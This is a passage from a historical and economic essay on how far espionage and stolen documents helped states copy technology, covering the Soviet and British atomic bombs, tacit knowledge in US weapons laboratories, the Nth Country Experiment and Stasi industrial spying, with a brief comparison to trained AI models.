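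With so much money available, the government paid for both enriched uranium and plutonium, and for more than one type of reactor. The intelligence helped Kurchatov set priorities, but the country still paid to try the alternatives.

Soviet scientists also checked the documents and their own results against each other. According to The New York Review of Books, Khariton's team repeated everything because it could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. A spy could make an honest mistake, and Beria still worried about deliberate ones. The US government unintentionally helped with the checking in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. The report left out the most sensitive details but confirmed much of what the spies had reported. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared its first two editions sentence by sentence and noticed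 that the second omitted a remark about a problem with reactors, which alerted them to the problem's importance.

Khariton ran the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos from the spring of 1946. He told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. OSTI calls the Soviet and American bombs virtually identical in design. Holloway doubts that the copy was exact, since reproducing every detail would have cost more.

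A design that had already worked also suited Beria, who knew no physics and distrusted the physicists. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the Special Committee, complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. When scientists showed Beria a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could know it was not some other metal. Immediately after the 1949 test, he drove to see a physicist who had watched American tests in 1946 and asked whether the explosion had looked the same. As with the Tu-4, officials could judge the work by comparing it with an American original, without having to trust their own experts.

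### What the documents did not supply

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Uranium had been found in Soviet Central Asia, but in April the country's uranium mines had only 565 workers, and donkeys and camels were carrying ore out of the Pamir mountains. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, was trying to keep the rest of the world's supply in Western hands. In December he claimed to control about 90 per cent of it. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that they were about to hand over to the Soviet Union.

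A Soviet team that included Khariton found another 100 tons of uranium hidden in a German town called Neustadt. Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which helped eastern Europe supply most of the uranium for the early project. According to Soviet figures from 1951, more than 600,000 people worked on the programme in some way. About half of them mined or prospected for uranium, more than 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and nuclear plants.

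Kurchatov's experimental reactor needed about 50 tons of very pure uranium, mostly as metal. A Soviet institute had made its first ingot, weighing just over a kilogram, in December 1944. To produce tons of the metal, the government turned to a former munitions plant near Moscow and to Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium for the German wartime programme. CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* reports that Riehl went over to the Russians with his whole research team. He later became the only German named a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour.

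Shamberg reports that Soviet specialists proudly claimed to have taken six months to solve the problem of producing uranium metal, compared with 23 months in the United States. Riehl's team may explain much of the difference. The Soviet Union had acquired both people who had done the job before and the German uranium for them to work on.

The reactor also needed unusually pure graphite. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to adopt a new process and replace all its equipment before it could make any. The experimental reactor first ran in December 1946, four years after the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi started the world's first in Chicago.

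A much larger reactor, to produce plutonium for bombs, started near Chelyabinsk in the Urals in June 1948. Prisoners had put up the building, and engineers had trouble with the reactor from the start and had to shut it down. Holloway remembers the closure as lasting a year, but the bomb test came only fourteen months after the reactor started, so the closure was probably shorter. The Soviet attempt to enrich uranium went worse, and the country had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by A. K. Kruglov, Holloway notes that haste in both kinds of plant also damaged the environment and workers' health.

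The spies could describe American components but could not send tested ones, so Khariton's laboratory had to make and test its own. It also had to recruit and train people to do this, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

### Missing skill or missing materials?

A plant may produce nothing because its workers lack skill or because they lack materials, and the remedies differ. The workers were short of materials if more ore or another factory would have let them finish sooner, and short of skill if they had both but could not get the process to work.

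Dennis argues that the Soviet Union had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge. Even with the plans, it took four years to build an entire nuclear industry, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Mackenzie and Spinardi make the same comparison and stress that the Soviet project had some of Europe's most sophisticated physicists and Stalin's full support. They accept that producing plutonium in a devastated country took a massive effort. But they also think it important that Fuchs's information did not solve every design problem, so Soviet engineers had to develop the skills themselves.

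Soviet engineers surely had to learn a great deal, but it is less clear that this delayed the bomb, since people can learn while they wait for fuel. In a reply to a reader of *Why spy?*, his article on the Los Alamos spies, the historian Wellerstein (2015) says that most of the work of building a nuclear weapon is in making the fuel. The spies supplied some information about that work, but the Soviet Union had to figure out most of it alone. American spending supports his point, since according to Ord, separating uranium accounted for about 60 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, before counting spending on plutonium.

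The dates of the two projects give some idea of where the Soviet Union lost time.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale project begins | August 1942 | August 1945 |
| Experimental reactor runs | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| Production reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Start of project to first test | 35 months | 48 months |

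The Soviet project took thirteen months longer than the American one, and twelve of those months came before the experimental reactor ran. After that, the United States took 31 months to reach a test and the Soviet Union took 32. Kurchatov was short of uranium during the early period, and the twelve-month gap is about as long as the year he thought the German uranium had saved him. The match is only rough, because both countries had done research before their crash programmes began, which makes the starting dates a little arbitrary. Still, it is hard to blame the early gap mainly on missing skill when the Soviet Union had so little uranium to practise on.

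Later, too, the fuel seems to have arrived last. Khariton's laboratory had been working on the bomb for two years before the production reactor started. Holloway says that the first Soviet bomb would have used uranium instead of plutonium if the enrichment plant had produced its fuel first.

A shortage of materials does not explain the whole delay. By 1948 the engineers at Chelyabinsk had a reactor and the uranium to run it, but they still had to shut it down. The enrichment plant's problems look even more like a lack of skill, because they continued for years after the uranium supply had improved. A lack of skill therefore probably delayed the first bomb, but more in running the plants than in designing the weapon. This fits Dennis's argument about the whole nuclear industry better than it fits Mackenzie and Spinardi's emphasis on design.

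There was also a much earlier delay, unrelated to either shortage. The MAUD summary reached Moscow almost eight years before the test, and for nearly half of that time Stalin had more urgent uses for his scientists and factories.

### How much time espionage saved

Western experts were surprised by how fast the Soviet Union built its bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* says the Soviet test came nearly three years sooner than American experts had predicted. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast of five years that accounted for Soviet scientific talent and access to uranium. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed part of the Manhattan Project, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970.

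The bomb was late by Soviet standards, though. Kurchatov had promised it for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they would miss the date. Kurchatov knew more about the stolen documents than anyone in the country, yet he underestimated the remaining work by about two years. Project leaders are often too optimistic, but the mistake suggests how easy it is to read a good description of a bomb and overlook the industry needed to build it.

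Most estimates are that espionage saved the Soviet Union between one and two years. OSTI says it probably brought the bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range, and cites the historian Richard Rhodes for two years. Rhodes's main reason is that Kurchatov learned about the plutonium route from spies in March 1943. Without them, he would have had to wait for the Smyth Report in August 1945.

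This gave Kurchatov a head start of 29 months, but he could not make full use of it because for most of that time he had a few dozen staff and hardly any uranium. He still began designing the experimental reactor in 1943, and the spies also told him things about the bomb that the Smyth Report left out. However, if the fuel supply determined when the bomb could be tested, knowing the design earlier would have brought the test forward by less than the time it saved the designers.

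Wellerstein thinks it is hard to estimate how much time the espionage saved, because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the intelligence and redid all of the work. Repeating a calculation is easier for someone who has seen the answer, and a team that knows which approach succeeded can avoid some dead ends, but nobody recorded how many the Soviet project avoided. One to two years seems a reasonable guess. Kurchatov said that 100 tons of German uranium saved a year on his first reactor, which is close to the low end of the estimates for the entire espionage effort.

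Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that needs an atomic bomb to set it off, came close to being an experiment on the value of stolen documents. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of the ideas that American scientists had discussed at Los Alamos in 1946. The Soviet government set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs, and gave the intelligence to Zeldovich's group but not to Igor Tamm's. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The American ideas that Fuchs had reported were misleading, because the Americans had not yet worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb.

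Sakharov's first design was much less powerful than the bomb the United States had tested in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable type until November 1955. That three-year gap, with little useful help from spies, was still shorter than the four-year gap for the first atomic bomb. By then the Soviet Union had its own mines, reactors and experienced weapons designers.

### The British bomb

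Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had people who had worked on the American bomb. It also shared in the Western supply of uranium. But the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended American cooperation, and Britain had to continue alone. The British government formally decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union.

Dennis points out that the Soviet Union and Britain started with the same source, Fuchs. The Soviet Union had his documents, while Britain had Fuchs himself, who returned from Los Alamos in 1946 to work on the British programme and continued to spy on it until shortly before he confessed in January 1950. Both countries had trouble copying the American plutonium bomb. The British changed the design because they worried that their weapon might arm itself by accident. Dennis describes the result as slightly different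 from the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi call it significantly different, and add that the British effort took longer than the Manhattan Project and ran into many practical problems.

British scientists had helped design a weapon at Los Alamos, but Britain built its own bomb after the Soviet Union did. If tacit knowledge about bomb design had been the main obstacle, Britain should have had a large advantage. This is some evidence that fuel production determined how quickly both countries built a bomb. The scientists' experience was of limited use to engineers who had to build reactors and extract plutonium.

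But we can't conclude from this comparison that having Fuchs and his colleagues in person was worth little, because Stalin put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the bomb, many of them prisoners, and Britain's effort was far smaller. British experience may have saved years, while a smaller budget and less urgency added more years than that. To separate these effects, we would need a country with Britain's staff and the Soviet Union's resources. The nearest example is the Manhattan Project, which had no earlier bomb design to copy.

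## How much weapons work depends on unwritten skill

The Soviet and British programmes had to produce their own fuel, so it is hard to tell how much of their time went on learning to design a weapon. The American weapons laboratories had plenty of fuel after the war, so anything their designers still found difficult is better evidence about skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi relied heavily on evidence from these laboratories when they argued that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge and that the world could in a sense "uninvent" them.

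MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the ability to build nuclear weapons could be lost, because skills decay without practice and die out if nobody passes them on. Most people assume this is impossible because the physics is in textbooks, and MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that the explicit knowledge will stay public. But suppose every country stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for, say, two generations. Engineers who wanted to start again would have the old drawings and records, but nobody who had ever worked from them. They would have to reinvent much of the work, and it might be no easier the second time.

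### What designers know

Part of the evidence comes from work on the first atomic bomb. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. It had taken on extra work, such as purifying plutonium, but the physicists had also badly underestimated the practical engineering. This does not prove the missing knowledge was tacit, since engineers in other fields might already have had some of it in writing.

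The interviews are more direct evidence. Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi talked to nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and its younger rival, Livermore in California. By then, designers were using computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, so if explicit knowledge could ever be enough, it should have been enough at these laboratories.

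Weapons designers did not think their computer programs captured everything they needed to know. One said that the programs explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the power of the test explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They therefore relied on what they called judgement to decide which results to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. One designer had tried to put all of this judgement into a classified textbook and had given up.

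New designers learned by working beside experienced ones. Even someone with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another thought it had about seventy in the late 1980s. Designers also relied on senior colleagues to review each proposal, and one designer guessed that only one proposal in twenty reached a full test.

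Factory work also required judgement. The written specifications were never complete, and workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part arrived with a scratch, the factory often had to ask a designer whether the scratch mattered. Livermore's designers were handling 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon.

Many of the people who gave this evidence opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so it suited them to say that computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply, fairly convincingly, that the role of tacit knowledge was not denied by the minority who favoured a ban, or by the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs.

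A pause in US weapons testing provides evidence that does not depend on people's opinions of their own importance. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and staff came to trust their calculations more, especially as some of the older designers left. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Three years is a short time compared with two generations. However, the designers had lost both test data and experienced colleagues, and it is not clear which loss caused the mistake.

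A more serious limitation is that almost everyone interviewed had worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error. A crude weapon would presumably need less judgement, as MacKenzie and Spinardi accept. They also note that three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had. Lack of skill may therefore hinder a country's first weapon more than its later ones.

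Because of such doubts, they claim only a qualified kind of uninvention. Engineers starting again would know that a bomb was possible, which would save them from many dead ends. Nuclear power stations and other industries would preserve some of the skills. Nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon. Permanent disarmament would still require that the fuel be controlled and that governments no longer want the weapons.

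Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has criticised the uninvention hypothesis and proposed a "transactional" view of designers' tacit knowledge. On a view of this kind, skill exists in people's continuing dealings with colleagues, instruments and materials, rather than as a fixed stock that each designer holds until death. If that is right, skill need not disappear after testing ends, because designers can form new judgement from simulations and non-nuclear experiments. But their skill might then differ slightly from their predecessors', and without a test it would be hard to know.

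The weapons laboratories worry about losing skill by accident. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, assessed Livermore about twenty years after the last American nuclear test and concluded that neither its working environment nor its data management system did enough to pass on tacit knowledge. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted much of an issue of its magazine to preserving knowledge, including changes in how it teaches people about weapons.

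### Copying with the documents in hand

MacKenzie and Spinardi built on the work of Harry Collins, a British sociologist who had studied how scientists copy one another's equipment. In the early 1970s Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser recently developed at a Canadian defence laboratory. Published descriptions of the laser existed, but Collins found nobody who had got one working from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had built one themselves, and talking to somebody who only knew a lot about the laser was not enough.

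Even people who had built a working laser could not always say which details mattered. The length of one electrical connection was crucial, but a circuit diagram does not show how long a wire should be. Some laboratories had kept the connection short only because they were copying the layout of an earlier laser. Rival laboratories also withheld some information, so part of the difficulty was ordinary secrecy.

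Livermore looks like a similar case with much higher stakes. When it opened in September 1952, its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written and use the national stock of fuel. But few of the about forty people from Berkeley who formed its core had any experience designing weapons, and around twenty of them were physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. The laboratory's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected power, and the laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955.

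Livermore's failures are better evidence about building a successor to a weapon than about copying one. The laboratory had deliberately chosen to depart from Los Alamos's designs, and an experienced laboratory might also have failed with the new ones. Its staff had full access to a working design but could not tell from it which changes would work. Dennis takes the failures as an excellent example of how little documents can do without experience, but the first tests of the foreign programmes, which had much less help, all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against their view.

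Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in some American warheads, is closer to a pure case of copying, because the United States was trying to reproduce its own material. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the plant that made it closed after the last W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, was finished in 1989. In 2000 officials decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish the W76. Most of the original workers were no longer available, so engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warhead depended on an impurity in the original. The engineers had to change the process to put the impurity back, and they did not get the process recertified until 2008.

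GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that the first refurbished W76 had come a year late, in September 2008, and that the Fogbank problems had cost $69 million to address. It also said that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The agency had kept few records, and almost all the expert staff had left. The NNSA denied this in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said that starting any complex process brings problems, but conceded that losing experienced staff had made these worse.

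The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the GAO report as evidence of bad management, not of missing expertise. The Arms Control Association similarly blames an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety and poor oversight. Both are probably right about the missed deadline, since better managers would have allowed more time. But even with better managers, the engineers would not have known that they needed an impurity. The original workers may not have been able to tell them either, since they would presumably have written it down if they had known that it mattered.

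### States that received designs or equipment

These American cases involve people who could get almost any document they wanted, in a rich country with a large weapons industry. Pakistan, Libya and Iraq had to look abroad for designs or equipment, so their experience is a better guide to what a thief could expect.

Pakistan may be the best test, because it reportedly received both a design and fuel. American officials have said China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested. Dennis, citing news reports, says China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. One American official reportedly compared China's help to a recipe, which does not guarantee a good cake on the first try. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a statement that Pakistan still needed several years to master the design.

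Dennis thinks China's help had little effect on the speed of Pakistan's programme. That is hard to know, because nobody can say how long Pakistan would have taken without it, and all of this evidence comes from officials and journalists describing a secret programme. But if the reports are accurate, a shortage of fuel cannot explain the whole delay, though it might in the Soviet case. Pakistan also drew on what A. Q. Khan, who became the best-known figure in its programme, had learned about uranium enrichment while working at URENCO, a European enrichment company.

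Khan later went into business himself and apparently promised Libya a turnkey system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had already bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. A complete weapons industry would have needed many more skilled people, and Libya would have depended on its supplier for all of them. Dennis's doubts are reasonable but untested, because the full system does not seem to have arrived before Libya gave up its programme in 2003.

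Iraq got much further. Its programme probably began in the mid-1970s, and international inspectors examined it in unusual detail after the 1991 Gulf War. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat it as a test of whether a country can use money to make up for a lack of skill. Iraq had money, computers and a relatively large technical workforce. Its scientists searched the open literature thoroughly, and its agents bought specialised equipment from companies in seven industrial countries. After about fifteen years it still had no bomb. Its designers had produced at least five designs but had not settled on a final one. An American weapons designer judged the designs primitive but steadily improving. One assessment called the lack of skilled personnel the programme's "Achilles heel".

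The programme had other setbacks too. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, which pushed the programme towards uranium enrichment, a harder way of getting fuel. Foreign governments intercepted some purchases, and the 1991 Gulf War ended the work. By then Iraq had not produced enough fuel for even one weapon, so a finished design would not have given it a bomb. But the shortage of skilled people affected fuel production as well as design, much as it had at the Soviet plants.

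### The Nth Country Experiment

Some of the best evidence on the other side also comes from Livermore. In 1964 its managers wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. They named the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the main records, but government censors have removed most of the technical content.

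The laboratory first chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, to work on the project half-time. Robert Selden, a young physicist serving in the army, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had experience with weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden later said that all he had known about explosives was that one was called TNT.

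According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the participants spent three person-years designing the weapon over about two and a half years. They submitted their final design in September 1966 and a full draft report in December, and the laboratory tested the design on paper the following April. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, eventually told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

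Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design were more critical. They disagreed with some of the calculations and thought the team was too confident in its estimate of the explosion's power. They also pointed out that the team had chosen the harder of two approaches partly because it was a more interesting problem, while a real government might have preferred a quick result. The team believed it could have finished an easier design much sooner.

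Three beginners at Livermore produced a design that experts thought would work, without an experienced colleague to teach them. This is difficult to reconcile with a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, although an advanced weapon may still require ten years of apprenticeship. Livermore allowed the beginners to communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them whether they were on the right track. The rule also slowed them down, because they could not talk through their ideas with other specialists and spent a lot of time wording their questions and working out what the answers meant.

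They had considerable advantages, though. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of research published since 1945. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done the same, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. When they needed the result of an experiment, they asked the committee, whose members were senior Livermore staff standing in for the laboratories of an imaginary country. A real country would have had to do those experiments itself, and do them well enough to get the right answer.

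Most importantly, the team had to assume that any material could be made in any shape. The purpose was to keep manufacturing and procurement out of the experiment, so it tested only whether people could design a weapon on paper. Livermore did estimate some production costs. In 1960s prices, a plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, and running it would take several hundred people and around $10 million a year. The estimate assumes that the plant works.

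Frank himself did not conclude that documents were enough. In a later briefing, he recalled the popular belief after the war that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would expect transferring knowledge and understanding to be much harder.

The experiment and the Soviet case together suggest that unwritten skill matters less for designing a basic weapon than MacKenzie and Spinardi first imply. The experiment barely weakens the argument that such skill matters in the factory and the fuel plant.

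### Skill built into equipment

Machines now do much of the weapons work that depended on people's skill in the 1940s, as they do for the DNA-copying method that once needed "golden hands". Dennis makes the same point about the cyclotron, noting that a company can now buy a sophisticated particle accelerator for industrial use.

MacKenzie and Spinardi call a technology "black boxed" when people can use it without knowing what happens inside. By the mid-1990s, anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and calculations that had once occupied rooms full of people took almost no effort. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that black boxing makes weapons work easier, but doubt that it removes the need for skill. Iraq had many of the right machines, but its staff still needed time to learn to use them and had to develop a good deal of the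 technology themselves.

The market may explain much of the difference between a successful black box and Iraq's purchases. Thousands of laboratories copy DNA in much the same way, so a manufacturer has good reason to make its machine reliable and easy to use, and to send someone to fix it when it breaks. The very few customers who want to build nuclear weapons have to combine machines intended for other purposes, often without telling the suppliers why, and they cannot call the suppliers for help. Each machine replaces the skill needed for one step, but the buyer still needs the skill to connect the steps.

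In this respect, a trained AI model is more like the DNA machine than like Iraq's equipment. The model's developer built it for customers who could not have made it themselves, and took care that they could use it without understanding how it works.

### Slower, but not stopped

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", not a "show stopper". The dates are at least consistent with this. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate chronology, the United States took three years from the start of its project to its first test, while France took about five, China nine and India ten. The later countries took longer even though they had more published science to draw on and knew that a bomb was possible. But most of them also had less money and industry than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi rightly refuse to use these figures to estimate how long it takes to learn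 to design a weapon.

A counterexample to Dennis would be a country that had the fuel, the money and a firm commitment but gave up because its engineers could not learn the work. None of these countries fits. Pakistan eventually succeeded, and outsiders did much to stop Iraq and Libya. Such a case could be missing from the record, though, because a government that quietly abandoned a bomb project as too difficult would have little reason to announce it. Dennis also qualifies his claim. He thinks a country will be difficult to stop if it has the resources, the time and a civilian nuclear power programme, and makes the bomb a priority. He gives North Korea as an example. For a country without those things, a long delay might be enough to end the project.

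The delay gives other states time to negotiate, impose sanctions or block purchases while engineers are failing and trying again. Iraq worked on its programme for fifteen years, during which Israel bombed a reactor, and still had not finished when the Gulf War began. A shortage of skill did not stop Iraq by itself, but it left time for other things to do so. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly compare tacit knowledge to friction. They suggest that in a disarmed world with good inspections, other countries might discover an attempt to rebuild nuclear weapons before it succeeded.

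Dennis wants governments to interfere with how weapons builders learn, as well as with their access to materials and equipment. This is difficult because skilled people can move. The United States set up several programmes to stop former weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad, but Dennis reports that Iran appears to have hired one from the former Soviet Union. Such a recruit could save years of trial and error, and would be much harder for customs officers to spot than a shipment of machinery.

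Other states can use the extra time only if they know about the programme and can judge how far it has got. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article, American intelligence followed South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail. But intelligence agencies misjudged what Iraq's engineers could do. They expected Iraq to start from where other countries had got to, not to go back to a Manhattan Project enrichment method that the United States had long since abandoned. The Soviet test of 1949 also surprised American experts, and left the United States less time to respond than its government had expected.

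## What copying costs, and whether complex weapons are harder to copy

Dennis thinks a lack of skill slows copiers but seldom stops them, which leaves the question of how much copying costs. This is hard to estimate for weapons, because governments hide their accounts and rarely develop the same weapon twice. Economists have better figures for ordinary products, and two economists have estimated how much one country gained from twenty years of industrial spying.

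### What imitators pay

In 1981, Mansfield and his colleagues published the first study to measure the cost of imitation. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes how they collected data from large firms in the north-eastern United States on 48 new products, mostly chemicals, drugs and electronics. On average, bringing out a legal copy cost about 65 per cent as much as bringing out the original and took about 70 per cent as long.

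The savings were modest because an imitator has to do much more than work out the design. Mansfield's team counted the cost of prototypes, plant and equipment, and starting up production and marketing. Suppose an inventor spends $100 million on a product and an imitator spends $65 million, including $40 million for the factory and start-up. Even perfect stolen documents could save the imitator only the other $25 million, so the ratio of its costs to the inventor's could not fall below 0.40.

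The ratio varied widely around this average. For about half the products it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, and for about one in seven the copy cost at least as much as the original. Mansfield attributes many of these high costs to know-how that the innovator had gained from making related products and that no patent disclosed. By contrast, without patents, a rival could often find out what was in a new drug and start making it quickly and cheaply. A state that copies a weapon can ignore patents, but for most products this would not save much. The firms estimated that a patent typically added 11 per cent to the cost of imitation, or about 30 per cent for prescription drugs.

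No rival had yet copied 14 of the 48 products, so for these the team used the innovating firm's own estimate, and a firm may exaggerate how hard its product is to copy. The time ratio is still useful for comparing weapons projects. Based on the dates of the government orders, it was about 0.9 for the Tu-4 and 1.4 for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Both were slow compared with Mansfield's sample, though some of his products took longer to copy than to invent.

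Mansfield's imitators worked without the innovator's help. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the resources that companies used to transfer a manufacturing technology to another country when they wanted the recipient to succeed. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, reports that Teece studied 26 projects and left out knowledge already contained in equipment, blueprints and specifications. Passing on and absorbing the rest took an average of 19 per cent of the total project cost, ranging from 2 to 59 per cent. A thief who steals the blueprints gets none of this other knowledge and has nobody to explain it, so he would probably spend more rediscovering it than Teece's firms spent transferring it.

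Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to the person who needs it in a form that person can use. Some information is sticky because it is tacit, and some because there is so much of it that nobody knows which part will matter. A scientist trying to copy a gravitational-wave detector pointed out that the critical detail might be how the original builder glued on a part, including the journal his technician always put on top as a weight. Von Hippel also describes a study of 27 breakdowns in machines that assembled circuit boards. None of the facts the engineers needed was expensive to send from the factory to their laboratory, but they could not tell which ones they needed until they had begun the diagnosis, so they went back and forth between the two sites about twice for each problem. A spy is in a worse position, because the engineers at home may not know what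 to ask for until their first copy fails, and by then the spy may have lost access.

### What East Germany gained from spying

East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, kept a database of the information that its informants sent back from the West. It survived the end of the regime by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used its 189,725 entries from 1970 to 1989 to estimate what the spying was worth. They matched the keywords on each entry to 16 sectors of the economy, such as chemicals and electronics. They then compared the flow of stolen information with changes in productivity, meaning how much a sector produced from a given amount of labour and capital. Their main result, leaving out the control variables, is:

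$$\Delta g = -0.049\,s$$

- $g$ is the natural logarithm of West German productivity in a sector divided by East German productivity in the same sector, and $\Delta g$ is its change over three years.
- $s$ is the number of items the Stasi had received about that sector in the previous three years, for every million euros of the sector's output.

The controls account for differences in patenting, the initial size of the gap, and anything constant within a sector or common to all sectors in a given year. The standard deviation of $s$, a measure of how much it typically varied, was 1.4 items. An increase of that size reduced the gap by 1.4 × 0.049, or about 7 per cent. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) reports that the final version of the paper puts the reduction at 7.3 percentage points.

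The Stasi might have sent its spies to sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson ran two tests that used only variation the Stasi had not planned. One relied on informants who were already active in 1970, and the other on the drop in information when a productive informant stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. Glitz and Meyersson also tested whether Stasi reports predicted the productivity, relative to West Germany, of 18 other rich countries that did not receive the reports, and found no consistent effect.

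In the published version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. On that estimate, spying raised the ratio by about 15 per cent, the figure in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), which values the gain at about 10 billion euros a year. By the working paper's figures, East Germany was only about 35 per cent as productive as West Germany in 1989, so without its spies it might have been at 30 per cent. The working paper had estimated a much smaller fall in the ratio without espionage, of about 2 per cent, so it is more certain that spying helped than how much. Either way the spying was probably good value, since the Stasi's science and technology section had only about 260 full-time staff in 1988, not counting its informants.

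The gains per item were much larger where East Germany was already close to the West German level:

| Size of the initial productivity gap | Effect of one more item per million euros of output on $g$ |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Largest quarter | −0.032 (not statistically significant) |

Glitz and Meyersson suggest that East German engineers in the more advanced sectors had the absorptive capacity to use what they received. This is better evidence for applying Cohen and Levinthal's theory to espionage than Cohen and Levinthal's data on American firms, which involved no spying. It still calls for caution, because the sectors with small productivity gaps probably included food and energy supply, where East Germany's measured productivity sometimes matched or exceeded West Germany's, and these are not obvious targets for high-technology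 theft. A sector far behind could also gain a lot if the spies sent enough. By the working paper's estimate, West German electronics was 416 per cent more productive than East German electronics in 1989, and would have been 562 per cent more productive without the spying.

Most of the stolen material seems to have been useless. The Stasi graded about 40 per cent of the items and rated only 2.8 per cent of those "very valuable", but each of these had more than seventy times the effect of an average item. Items of ordinary quality had no detectable effect. The grades were not very reliable, though, because items the Stasi rated poor also appeared to help.

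Sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the Stasi's technical espionage a failure because, she argues, secrecy clashed with the openness science needs and theft drew resources away from research. Glitz and Meyersson find that the gains outweighed this harm, but they measured productivity over three-year periods. If less research gradually weakened East Germany's ability to use what it stole, much of the damage would have come later, and the country ceased to exist in 1990.

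### The argument from complexity

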